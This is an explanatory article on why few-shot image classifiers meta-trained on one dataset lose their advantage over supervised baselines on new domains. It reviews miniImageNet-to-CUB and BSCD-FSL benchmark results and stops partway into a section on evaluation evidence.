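# Why few-shot models meta-trained on one domain do worse on new domains, and how evaluation shows it

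## What is a meta-learned few-shot model, and what does it mean to train it on one domain?

Few-shot classification means sorting images, or other inputs, into classes that have only a handful of labelled examples each. Deep networks usually need many labelled images per class, which in some fields are impossible to get. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of rare skin diseases and aircraft wreckage in satellite photographs. A large network trained from scratch on five images of a class will fit those images but do poorly on others. Few-shot methods therefore learn from other classes that have plenty of labelled images, and they differ in how they transfer that knowledge to the classes with few.

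Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is one family of few-shot methods. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes it as two nested algorithms, an inner one that solves a small task and an outer one that alters the inner one so that it does better on tasks of that sort. The paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work, but the best-known few-shot image classifiers of this family date from 2016 and 2017. Researchers mostly trained and tested them within a single collection of images. When the test images come from another collection, these classifiers often lose their advantage over a network trained to classify in the ordinary way, and sometimes they do much worse.

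### A 5-way 5-shot episode

Few-shot problems come in units called episodes, or tasks. A 5-way 5-shot episode has five classes, say dalmatian, vase, crab, school bus and guitar, with five labelled photographs of each. Those 25 photographs form the support set, from which the model has to learn the classes. It then has to classify the query set, which holds other photographs of the same classes. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) uses 16 queries per class, or 80 per 5-way episode. Random guessing would get one in five of these right on average. An N-way K-shot episode has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so its support set holds N × K images.

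Class labels apply only within an episode. Dalmatians may be class 1 in one episode and class 4 in another, so the network can't rely on memorising which output belongs to dalmatians and has to work out the label from the support set.

Much of the training material comes from miniImageNet, a benchmark that *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) drew from the much larger ImageNet collection. It has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each. Most later work splits them into 64 base classes for training, 16 validation classes for monitoring it, and 20 novel classes for the test. In each episode of meta-training (also called episodic training), a program picks five of the 64 base classes at random and fills a support set and a query set from their photographs. The model classifies the queries using the support set, and the loss on the queries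 determines a small change to the weights. Chen and colleagues run 40,000 episodes for 5-shot models and 60,000 for 1-shot models. There are about 915 million ways to pick five base classes in order, so tasks are practically unlimited, but they all reuse the same 38,400 photographs. At test time the program builds episodes from the novel classes instead, and the usual score is the average accuracy over several hundred of them.

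The word "episode" and the training recipe both go back to the Matching Networks paper. Vinyals and colleagues justify the recipe by the principle that "test and train conditions must match". If the model will be tested on tasks with five unfamiliar classes and a few examples of each, it should be trained on tasks of the same form.

### Four meta-learners

Four methods from 2016 and 2017 appear in nearly all the comparisons. Each has an embedding network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes all four in a single framework. Each method uses the support set $S$ to compute the probability of every class for a query image $x$, and training minimizes the loss on the queries. The methods differ in how they use the support set to compute these probabilities.

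Matching Networks compare the query with every support image. In their simplest form,

$$p(y=k\mid x,S)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} a(x,x_i),\qquad a(x,x_i)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x_i)))}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x_j)))}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In a 5-way 5-shot episode the query gets 25 weights that add up to 1, and the probability of "crab" is the sum of the five weights on the crab photographs. The network does not change when new classes arrive. Because the cosine stays between −1 and 1, the formula cannot give the right class a probability above about 65 per cent in such an episode, even when the features separate the classes perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine by a constant before the exponential. Vinyals and colleagues also describe a more elaborate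 version, in which the features of each image depend on the rest of the support set.

Prototypical Networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, introduced, reduce each class to a single point. The prototype $c_k$ is the mean of the features of the class's support images $S_k$, and a query goes to the nearest prototype:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\theta(x_i),\qquad p(y=k\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}$$

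Suppose a query lies at squared distances 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the five prototypes. The exponentials of the negative distances are roughly 0.368, 0.050, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002, so the nearest class gets a probability of about 0.83. If that class is correct, the loss is −log 0.83, or about 0.19, and training adjusts the weights to move the query closer to its own prototype and farther from the others.

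Using the mean makes sense because it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support features. When the negative squared distance is expanded, the term $\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class and drops out. This leaves $2c_k^\top f_\theta(x)-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$, a linear classifier with weights $2c_k$ and bias $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$. A Prototypical Network therefore ends in the same kind of layer as an ordinary image classifier, but the layer's weights are computed from the support set by a formula instead of fitted. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, and the method is the same as Matching Networks if both use the same distance. Snell and colleagues match training to test except in the number of classes. They train on episodes with more classes than the test will have, 20-way for 5-shot and 30-way for 1-shot, and conjecture that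 harder episodes force finer distinctions.

In Relation Networks the comparison itself is something the model learns. Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compare*, add a second small network $g_\phi$, the relation module. For each class the method sums the feature maps of the K support images, joins the result to the feature map of the query, and passes the pair through $g_\phi$, which returns a relation score between 0 and 1:

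$$r_k=g_\phi\Big(\textstyle\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\theta(x_i),\; f_\theta(x)\Big)$$

The comma means that the two maps are joined along the depth dimension. In a 5-way episode, each query gets five scores and is assigned to the class with the highest. Training uses a squared error that pulls the right class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an average where the original has a sum, and Chen and colleagues replaced the squared error with a softmax to speed up training.

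Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks are metric-based methods, since all of them classify a query by comparing its features with those of the support set. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) is a gradient-based method. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights from which a few ordinary training steps on a small support set give a good classifier. The inner update is such a step. With $L_S$ for the loss on the support set and $\alpha$ for the step size,

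$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$$

The adapted weights $\theta'$ then classify the queries. The outer update changes the starting weights $\theta$ so that the adapted weights do better, summing the query loss $L_Q$ over a batch of episodes $i$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

Since $\theta'$ itself depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient has to pass through the inner step. For one step the chain rule gives

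$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta')=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2_\theta L_S(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta'}L_Q(\theta')$$

The second derivatives in the bracket take a lot of computation, so first-order MAML leaves them out and uses only the last factor. Chen and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues both use this version. At test time, MAML runs only the inner update, on the new episode's support set. Of the four methods in their standard forms, only MAML changes its weights in response to new classes, and it does so for only a few steps. Triantafillou and colleagues also combined two of the methods into Proto-MAML, which starts the last layer at the prototype weights $2c_k$ and $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$ and then takes MAML's gradient steps.

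### The supervised baseline

A simpler alternative to meta-learning is a supervised baseline, an ordinary image classifier trained on all the base classes at once, without episodes. On miniImageNet its last layer has 64 outputs, one for each base class, so that layer is no use for new classes. Researchers usually replace it with a new classifier for the classes in the test episode and keep the embedding network. Variants of the baseline differ in which new classifier they use and how much of the embedding network they update.

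Chen and colleagues call their simplest version Baseline. They freeze the embedding network and train a new linear layer on the support set for 100 iterations. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) also train a linear classifier on frozen features, which come from supervised or self-supervised training.

Baseline++ replaces the linear layer with a cosine classifier, both in training on the base classes and on the support set. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$, and the class probabilities follow from the angles between the image's features and these vectors:

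$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\tau_k\cos(f_\theta(x),w_k))}{\sum_j\exp(\tau_j\cos(f_\theta(x),w_j))}$$

Each class $k$ has a learned scale $\tau_k$. To get a low loss, the network must give all images of a class feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which reduces the variation within classes. The vectors $w_k$ act as prototypes, but they are fitted by training on the support set, whereas a Prototypical Network averages the support features of each class.

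Another variant, Classifier-Baseline, does no fitting at test time. *Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces this model, which averages the support features of each class and assigns a query to the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity to it. A Prototypical Network does almost the same at test time but uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of episodic training. The paper's second model, also called Meta-Baseline, continues training the finished Classifier-Baseline on episodes, which makes it a meta-learner with a supervised start.

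At the other end, some methods retrain the whole network on the support set. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) keeps even the old output layer and adds a new classifier on top of it. It sets the new weights for each class to the average of that class's support outputs, scaled to unit length, and then trains every weight for 25 passes at a very low learning rate. A transductive variant also uses the unlabelled query images, by rewarding confident predictions on them. This variant uses more information than a method that classifies each query by itself, and a fair comparison has to take this into account. Other methods retrain only part of the network. Guo and colleagues, for example, retrain the last one, two or three layers on the support set.

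Fine-tuning means further training on the support set, and it can update only the last layer or the whole network. Fine-tuning the whole network resembles MAML's inner update, but it takes more steps and starts from weights that were not optimised for this kind of adaptation. Comparisons between a meta-learner and a baseline often change both how the features were learned and how the model adapts to new classes, so a difference in accuracy does not by itself show which change is responsible.

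### What counts as a domain

Guo and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution $P$ over inputs and labels, that is, how often each kind of image occurs together with each label. In their cross-domain problem, the source domain (used for training) and the target domain (used for testing) have different distributions and share no classes. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition*, follow an older convention from transfer learning, in which a domain consists only of the inputs and their distribution, while the labels and the rule that assigns them make up the task. For example, relabelling the same bird photographs by wing colour instead of species creates a new domain under the joint definition, but a new task in the same domain under the older one. In the datasets that matter most here, images and labels change together, so the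 choice of definition makes no difference.

In practice, a domain is usually a whole dataset, with its own look and its own labels, and the base and novel classes are two parts of it. Training on one domain means that every meta-training episode comes from that one dataset. Taken strictly, the joint definition would make the 20 novel classes of miniImageNet a separate domain, because their labels differ from those of the 64 base classes, but few researchers apply it that way.

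Test classes can be new in two ways that people easily confuse. In a class-disjoint test, they come from the same dataset as the training classes, but they can also come from a different dataset. CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is used for both kinds of test. Chen and colleagues split it into 100 base, 50 validation and 50 novel species to test within one dataset. To test across datasets, they train on miniImageNet and take the validation and novel species from CUB.

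| Training classes | Test classes | New classes? | New dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 64 base classes | miniImageNet, 20 novel classes | yes | no |
| CUB, 100 base species | CUB, 50 novel species | yes | no |
| miniImageNet | CUB, 50 novel species | yes | yes |
| Objects in photographs | The same objects in drawings | no | yes |

The last row is domain adaptation, an older field in which the classes stay the same and only the look of the images changes. In cross-domain few-shot learning, both the classes and the look of the images change. CUB is a held-out domain for a model trained on miniImageNet, because none of CUB's classes were used in training. A model can also train on several datasets and be tested on a held-out one. The Meta-Dataset benchmark of Triantafillou and colleagues combines ten datasets and reserves two of them, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO,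 only for evaluation.

Even when base and novel classes come from the same dataset, the distance between them varies. The miniImageNet dataset splits its 100 classes at random into training, validation and test classes. The tieredImageNet dataset, a larger subset of ImageNet with 608 classes, groups its classes into 34 broad categories and splits them by category, so no category supplies both training and test classes.

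### The assumption of one task distribution

The formal case for meta-learning treats whole tasks the way ordinary machine learning treats single examples. There is a distribution $p(T)$ over tasks, and training looks for the knowledge $\omega$ that gives the lowest average loss on tasks from it:

$$\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\,L(T;\omega)$$

For a Prototypical Network, $\omega$ is the embedding weights, and for MAML it is the starting weights. Finn and colleagues draw the test tasks from the same $p(T)$ as the training tasks. The survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (2019) uses the same set-up but also requires the two sets of tasks to be disjoint. The theory behind this set-up is older than any of the four methods. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) assumes an "environment" of related tasks and proves, under certain restrictions, that a set of hypotheses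 that works well for enough training tasks will also work well for new tasks from the same environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formalism, holding out some tasks from the one distribution for validation and testing. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) adds a rule of thumb that the closer the training tasks are to a new task, the better the learner can use what it already knows.

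Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that the standard test on miniImageNet violates the assumption that training and test tasks are independent draws from one distribution over groups of five classes. If that distribution drew on a small pool of classes, thousands of training tasks would cover most of the pool, and the test tasks would almost surely repeat some training classes, but they never do. If the pool were very large, thousands of training tasks would include thousands of different classes, but they include only 64. They give handwriting recognition as an example that does fit the assumption, since each writer is one task and a random split of about 3,500 writers yields training and test tasks of the same kind.

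The argument is sound, but it applies less strongly to miniImageNet than the label "out of distribution" suggests. The classes were split at random, so before the split is made, five novel classes are as likely to be any particular group as five base classes are. The training tasks are not independent, however, because millions of possible tasks reuse the same 64 classes, and a model may fit those classes rather than the wider pool they came from. Setlur and colleagues reject the usual convention, which calls a test in-distribution whenever base and novel classes come from one dataset. The convention is best read as an approximation that is good for a random split and poorer for a split by category, like that of tieredImageNet.

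Some of the original papers worded the assumption more loosely. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) allows the test tasks to come from a different distribution, as long as it is similar to the training distribution. Vinyals and colleagues likewise expected their model to work on a different distribution of new labels, but warned that it would stop working as the test tasks moved far from the training tasks.

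Training on miniImageNet and testing on CUB breaks the strict version of the assumption and badly strains the loose one. CUB's bird species are not a random draw from the pool that supplied miniImageNet's classes, and both the images and the make-up of the tasks differ. A miniImageNet episode may require telling a bus from a dog, while every CUB episode consists of five kinds of bird, which may differ only in wing colour or bill shape. Guo and colleagues state formally that existing meta-learners implicitly assume equal source and target task distributions, which does not hold in cross-domain testing. The metric-based methods then apply an embedding, and in Relation Networks also a learned comparison, trained only on source-domain tasks, while MAML must correct its starting point in a few gradient steps.

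The broken assumption removes the reason to expect episodic training to help on birds, but it doesn't prove that a meta-learner must do worse than a supervised baseline. The baseline also learned its features from miniImageNet photographs, so the bird images are unlike its training images too. Whether episodic training still helps has to be tested by experiment. In the miniImageNet-to-CUB test run by Chen and colleagues, the plain Baseline did better than the meta-learners.

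## How was the loss of advantage first measured?

The first evidence of the problem came in 2016, in the paper by Vinyals and colleagues that introduced episodic training. They built two hard tests from the full ImageNet collection. One held out 118 random classes for testing, and the other held out every dog breed, also 118 classes. The supervised baseline was Inception, a large classifier trained on the remaining classes, and they used its features to match each query with its most similar support image. The Matching Network started from Inception's weights and trained further on random 5-way 1-shot episodes, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the extra episodic training.

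Matching Networks scored 93.2 per cent on the random classes, against 87.6 for Inception, and 58.8 on the dogs, against 59.8. The one-point difference on the dogs, reported without error margins, is best read as a tie, so the main finding is that a 5.6-point gain disappeared. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that this happened because a random training episode mixes very different classes, while a dog episode contains five breeds that look alike. They expected training on fine-grained episodes to help, but left that for later work. The test can't show whether the cause was the absence of dogs from training or the similarity of the classes within each test episode, since both changed at once.

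The same paper includes a successful transfer to another dataset. After training on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the model classified the handwritten digits of MNIST from one example of each digit. It got 72 per cent right, compared with about 63 per cent for the supervised baseline.

### One codebase for six methods

Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2019. Published accuracies came from different code, networks and training tricks, so the team implemented the four meta-learners and their own two baselines in one codebase. They trained every network from random weights, with the same optimizer and the same random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images, and averaged each score over 600 test episodes. With as many classes per training episode as in the original papers, none of the re-implemented meta-learners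 scored more than about two points below its published accuracy on miniImageNet, so poor re-implementation does not explain the results that follow.

The check also showed that earlier work had underrated the supervised baseline. With a small network of four convolutional layers (Conv-4), the previously reported 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 51.0 per cent for the baseline and 55.3 for Matching Networks. Chen and colleagues got 54.5 for the baseline without the random changes to the images and 62.5 with them. Matching Networks scored 63.5 under the same conditions, so its lead shrank from about four points to one. The choice of classifier also mattered. On the same features, a trained linear layer reached 62.5 per cent, while matching each query to its nearest support image, as Vinyals and colleagues had done in some of their baselines, reached 56.7.

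Chen and colleagues next compared five embedding networks, or backbones, ranging from four layers (Conv-4) to 34 (ResNet-34). On the CUB birds, with training and test species from the same dataset, the gaps between methods narrowed as the backbone got deeper. With Conv-4, the best and worst methods differed by 15 percentage points in 5-shot accuracy, and the plain Baseline was last with 64.2 per cent. With ResNet-18, the difference was under four points. They explain that a deeper network already gives images of the same class similar features, so methods designed to reduce variation within classes have less to add.

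The ranking also changed on miniImageNet. At 5-shot, Baseline was marginally the worst method with Conv-4, but with ResNet-18 it beat all four meta-learners, though its lead over Prototypical Networks was within the margin of error. These meta-learners had therefore lost their 5-shot advantage on miniImageNet even without a change of test dataset.

### Training on objects, testing on birds

The third setting trains on miniImageNet and tests on the 50 novel species of CUB. Chen and colleagues chose it because general photographs are easy to collect, while labelled images of narrow categories are scarce. They ran it with ResNet-18 at 5-shot. The table compares those results with the two within-dataset tests for the same network, with the difference from Baseline in brackets.

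| Method | CUB → CUB | miniImageNet → miniImageNet | miniImageNet → CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.85 | 74.27 | 65.57 |
| Baseline++ | 83.58 (+0.73) | 75.68 (+1.41) | 62.04 (−3.53) |
| Prototypical Networks | 86.64 (+3.79) | 73.68 (−0.59) | 62.02 (−3.55) |
| Relation Networks | 84.05 (+1.20) | 69.83 (−4.44) | 57.71 (−7.86) |
| Matching Networks | 84.45 (+1.60) | 68.88 (−5.39) | 53.07 (−12.50) |
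| MAML | 83.47 (+0.62) | 65.72 (−8.55) | 51.34 (−14.23) |

All four meta-learners score higher than Baseline in the first column and lower in the third. The 95 per cent margins run from about 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the smallest differences, such as MAML's lead on CUB, could be due to chance, but those in the last column could not. The margins cover only variation from the draw of test episodes, not variation between training runs of the same network.

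The first and last columns use the same 50 test species, so the whole fall between them comes from changing the training set. When miniImageNet replaces the 100 bird species used for training, Baseline loses 17 points, Prototypical Networks 25, Relation Networks 26, Matching Networks 31 and MAML 32. The meta-learners lose their advantage because their scores fall further than Baseline's.

The cross-domain test gave the meta-learners one advantage. Chen and colleagues chose which stage of meta-training to keep by measuring accuracy on the 50 validation species of CUB, so the choice relied on labelled bird images. The baselines trained for a fixed 400 passes over the base classes.

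Chen and colleagues order the three columns by how much the training and test classes differ. They place miniImageNet in the middle because its classes lie farther apart than bird species do in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its categories. Baseline does better relative to the other methods as the difference grows. This trend fits their account, but there are only three settings, and they differ in other ways. The CUB training set, for example, has roughly 6,000 photographs, against 38,400 for miniImageNet, and all its episodes are fine-grained. A firmer test needs many target datasets ranked by their distance from the training images, such as the satellite and medical images that Guo and colleagues used.

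Supervised training alone does not explain Baseline's lead on the birds. Baseline++ also learns from all base classes at once and does at least as well as Baseline within a dataset, but on the birds it drops to the level of Prototypical Networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that grouping the images of each base class tightly together, as Baseline++ does, may make the features harder to adapt to new classes.

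### Letting the meta-learners adapt

The baselines train a new classifier on each test episode, while the meta-learners adapt little or not at all. Chen and colleagues therefore asked how much the meta-learners would recover if they too could train on the support set, and gave each a version that suited its design:

- For Matching and Prototypical Networks, they froze the features and trained a new softmax classifier on the support set, as Baseline does.
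- For MAML, they raised the number of updates to 100, the number Baseline uses for its new layer.
- Relation Networks use feature maps that do not fit a plain linear layer. Here they split the five support images of each class into three support and two query images and trained the relation module on them for 100 epochs.

With adaptation at test time, Matching Networks and MAML improved markedly, most of all in the test on birds, and Relation Networks gained less. Prototypical Networks could get worse, especially when the training and test classes were similar. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the new classifier used at test time, which differs from the distance rule the features were trained for. They conclude that the meta-learners fall behind Baseline because they don't adapt, and they recommend that meta-training teach models how to adapt.

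The evidence that meta-learners lost their advantage because they did not adapt to the new domain is strong for Matching Networks but weaker for meta-learners in general. When Matching Networks and the baseline both freeze their features and fit a softmax classifier, they differ mainly in how the features were trained, and much of the gap closes. But Prototypical Networks took no gradient step on the birds and still matched Baseline++ (62.02% against 62.04%), which trains its new classifier for 100 iterations. MAML, the only meta-learner that did update its weights, came last. The amount and kind of adaptation must therefore matter, and the features themselves may too. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu et al., 2023) later showed by experiment that the choice of training method and the choice of adaptation method can be studied separately.

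### Where the meta-learners kept up

Two further experiments, in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper, limit the finding. In the first, the models train on the 1,597 Omniglot classes that remain after Latin characters are removed, and test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. The researchers inverted the colours of EMNIST to match Omniglot. With one example per class, the meta-learners scored between 70.4 and 75.6 per cent, against 63.9 for Baseline and 64.7 for Baseline++. With five examples, all six methods scored between 86.0 and 88.9 per cent.

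Chen and colleagues attribute the baselines' weak 1-shot results to overfitting, because this experiment used no random changes to the training images. They did not run it with such changes, so this explanation is a conjecture. The shift may also be mild. Both datasets consist of centred black-and-white characters, and the 1,597 base classes offer much more variety than miniImageNet's 64. The result agrees with the earlier success of Matching Networks on MNIST, and it means that a change of dataset alone does not make meta-learners do worse than the baselines.

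The second experiment changes the number of classes instead of the images. The meta-learners train on 5-way episodes of miniImageNet, and all the models are then tested on 20 classes at once. If meta-learners depend heavily on matching training and test conditions, they should lose more accuracy than Baseline, which does not train on episodes. With ResNet-18 at 5-shot, Baseline fell from 74.3 to 42.0 per cent, while Prototypical Networks fell from 73.7 to 45.0. Matching and Relation Networks fell by about as much as Baseline. Baseline++ did best, with 50.9. Chen and colleagues expected the 5-way training to handicap the meta-learners, but these results show no extra loss compared with plain Baseline. The change in the number of classes hurt the meta-learners less, relative to Baseline, than the move to birds did.

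### Six more pairs of datasets

The main cross-domain result comes from one pair of datasets, one backbone and 5-shot episodes. In 2021 another team released a code library re-implementing eighteen few-shot methods and used it to test most of them on six dataset pairs. The models trained on miniImageNet or the larger tieredImageNet, then classified dog breeds (Stanford Dogs), bird species (CUB) or car models (Stanford Cars). The backbone was ResNet-12, and each score averaged 10,000 test episodes instead of 600. The table gives 5-shot results from a later revision of the team's figures. Its last column is Meta-Transfer Learning, a method that first trains an ordinary classifier on all base classes, then continues with episodes.

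| Training → test | Baseline | Baseline++ | Prototypical Networks | Relation Networks | Meta-Transfer Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → Dogs | 69.54 | 65.62 | 65.80 | 57.96 | 72.11 |
| miniImageNet → CUB | 68.79 | 57.60 | 67.73 | 53.49 | 66.39 |
| miniImageNet → Cars | 50.72 | 37.17 | 41.53 | 31.70 | 46.77 |
| tieredImageNet → Dogs | 92.18 | 92.13 | 86.70 | 72.44 | 89.41 |
| tieredImageNet → CUB | 87.34 | 84.33 | 82.47 | 68.26 | 85.49 |
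| tieredImageNet → Cars | 50.72 | 50.29 | 48.51 | 37.91 | 53.94 |

The full comparison supports the main result. Eight of its methods train on episodes alone, without supervised pre-training, and at 5-shot none of them beats Baseline on any of the six pairs. The comparison does not include MAML, but ANIL, a MAML variant that adapts only the last layer, does badly throughout.

The replication also qualifies the finding in several ways. Meta-learners with a supervised start do much better than most of those without one, and Meta-Transfer Learning beats Baseline on two of the six pairs. At 1-shot, one meta-learner without such a start gets ahead of Baseline, though only on one pair: R2D2, which fits its final classifier by a closed formula, scores 52.2 per cent on miniImageNet → Dogs, against 51.2. Prototypical Networks beat Baseline++ by ten points on miniImageNet → CUB, so a cosine classifier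 can cost a supervised network more than episodes cost a meta-learner. Cars are hard for every method, and there the training set hardly helps Baseline at all. (Its score is identical in the two Cars rows, which may be a copying slip. The team's first version had 47.13 for miniImageNet → Cars.)

The size of the gap depends heavily on how well researchers train the meta-learner. In the first version of the comparison, Prototypical Networks trained on tieredImageNet scored 66.1 per cent on CUB, 21 points behind Baseline. In the revision they scored 82.5 per cent, about five points behind, while Baseline's score stayed the same. The training recipe probably caused the difference. The first version used the SGD optimizer for every method in its main comparison, and a later run with Adam raised the accuracy of Prototypical Networks on tieredImageNet itself from 75.3 to 83.3 per cent. Training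 every method with the same recipe can still be unfair, because the recipe may suit some methods better than others.

The dog results also call for some caution, because Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, as do both training sets. Testing on it therefore changes the task more than the image source.

The team drew a conclusion more favourable to episodes from its results on miniImageNet. When they took a network already trained to classify the base classes and trained it further on episodes, its accuracy rose in almost every 1-shot setting they tried. They inferred that supervised pre-training gives a good starting point that episodes can still improve. However, they ran that experiment only on miniImageNet, and Meta-Transfer Learning's mixed results across datasets only partly support the claim.

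Researchers still use the test that Chen and colleagues set up. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) trains on miniImageNet and reports accuracy over 600 five-way episodes on each of eight other datasets, including CUB. The models have changed more than the test. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) starts with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trains only the parts added on top of it on miniImageNet episodes. The encoder may therefore have seen the miniImageNet classes held out from episodic training, whereas Chen and colleagues started every network from random weights.

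## Does the gap grow as test images look less like the training images?

Chen and colleagues saw this trend across three settings that used only ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues looked for it in other kinds of image with their benchmark, BSCD-FSL (Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning). Every model trains on miniImageNet and then classifies images from four held-out domains: leaves of diseased crops (CropDiseases), satellite views of land (EuroSAT), close-up images of skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (ChestX).

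### Four domains and three criteria

Guo and colleagues ordered the four domains by three properties of natural photographs: perspective distortion, which makes near things look larger than far ones; semantic content, or whether the image shows a natural scene; and colour depth, which is one channel in an X-ray and three in a photograph.

| Dataset | Perspective distortion | Natural scene | Colour |
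|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | yes | yes | yes |
| EuroSAT | no | yes | yes |
| ISIC | no | no | yes |
| ChestX | no | no | no |

Each dataset lacks one more property than the one above it, so the order is based on judgement, not measurement. Researchers still use this order. For example, *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) tests on the same four datasets and ranks them the same way.

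All the networks are ResNet-10, and both the meta-learners and the supervised networks train for 400 epochs. The test episodes are 5-way, with 5, 20 or 50 examples and 15 queries per class, and every method is tested on the same 600 episodes. Guo and colleagues left open how to choose the best training settings when the target domain is so different. They therefore did not use labelled target images to help their meta-learners, whereas Chen and colleagues did in the test on birds.

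Guo and colleagues compared the four meta-learners from 2016 and 2017, and a newer one called MetaOpt, with a single network trained by ordinary classification. MetaOpt learns features that suit a linear classifier fitted to the support set. They adapted the ordinary network in several ways. The simplest method, like Baseline, freezes the features and fits a new linear classifier. Another, fine-tuning all layers, also updates the network's weights for 100 epochs. As a control, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of a network with random weights.

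### Averages over twelve results

Each method has twelve results, one for each combination of four datasets and three shot levels. The table shows the average over shot levels for each dataset and the average over all twelve results.

| Method | CropDiseases | EuroSAT | ISIC | ChestX | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 94.1 | 85.9 | 58.0 | 30.9 | 67.23 |
| Supervised, frozen | 92.9 | 82.1 | 51.2 | 30.7 | 64.24 |
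| Prototypical Networks | 86.2 | 78.7 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 59.78 |
| MetaOpt | 81.0 | 75.8 | 46.8 | 25.8 | 57.35 |
| Relation Networks | 78.2 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 26.0 | 54.48 |
| Random weights | 79.9 | 66.2 | 45.3 | 24.6 | 53.99 |
| Matching Networks | 67.1 | 65.3 | 45.7 | 22.7 | 50.21 |

Both supervised methods beat every meta-learner on every dataset. How much of the network was retrained made little difference. Updating only the last one, two or three layers gave averages between 67.2 and 67.4. Transductive fine-tuning reached 68.14, but it also uses the unlabelled queries. Feature-wise transformation, an add-on designed for cross-domain tests, lowered the average of each of the three metric-based methods that Guo and colleagues combined it with.

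In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report that "all meta-learning methods" trail simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points. The best of them, Prototypical Networks, trails by only 7.45 points, while MetaOpt trails by 9.9, Relation Networks by 12.75 and Matching Networks by 17.0. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 12.8, but it matches the deficit of Relation Networks, which rank in the middle of the seven meta-learning entries with complete results. The figure fairly describes a typical meta-learner in this benchmark, but it overstates the loss from choosing the best one.

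The abstract also reports that some meta-learners do worse than networks with random weights. On average this is true only of Matching Networks, and only when the 50-shot results are included. Over the 5-shot and 20-shot results alone, the two tie at 51.6 per cent. Between 20 and 50 shots, the accuracy of Matching Networks fell from 77.1 to 54.4 per cent on EuroSAT and from 76.4 to 58.5 on CropDiseases, although the extra examples should have helped. Guo and colleagues do not explain the drop, which looks more like a failure of that training run or set-up than an effect of domain shift.

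On CropDiseases, Relation Networks still did worse than random weights at all three shot levels, and MetaOpt did worse at 5 and 20 shots. Prototypical Networks and MAML beat random weights wherever they have a result. The random-weights control is also stronger than it sounds, because it fits a linear classifier to each support set, while Matching Networks compare images by a fixed rule.

### MAML's missing results

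MAML is not in the table because it ran out of memory at 50 shots, where the support set holds 250 images, so it has eight results instead of twelve. Guo and colleagues still report an average of 38.75 per cent for it, which would put it 15 points below random weights.

The eight results add up to 464.95. Dividing by twelve gives 38.75, so the published average counts each of the four missing results as an accuracy of zero. Dividing by eight gives 58.1. For a fair comparison the other methods need the same eight results:

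| Method | Average over 5-shot and 20-shot results |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 64.5 |
| MAML | 58.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | 58.1 |
| Matching Networks | 51.6 |
| Random weights | 51.6 |

MAML thus ties with the best meta-learner, 6.4 points behind fine-tuning. It also ranks higher than in Chen and colleagues' test on birds, where it came last. Guo and colleagues say that the memory problem affected MAML's score, and they left the method out of their summary chart, but a reader who takes the 38.75 from the text will badly misjudge MAML.

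### Why the fall in accuracy is weak evidence

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row of the main table. Guo and colleagues concluded that accuracy correlates with similarity to natural images, and that this correlation verifies the benchmark's design.

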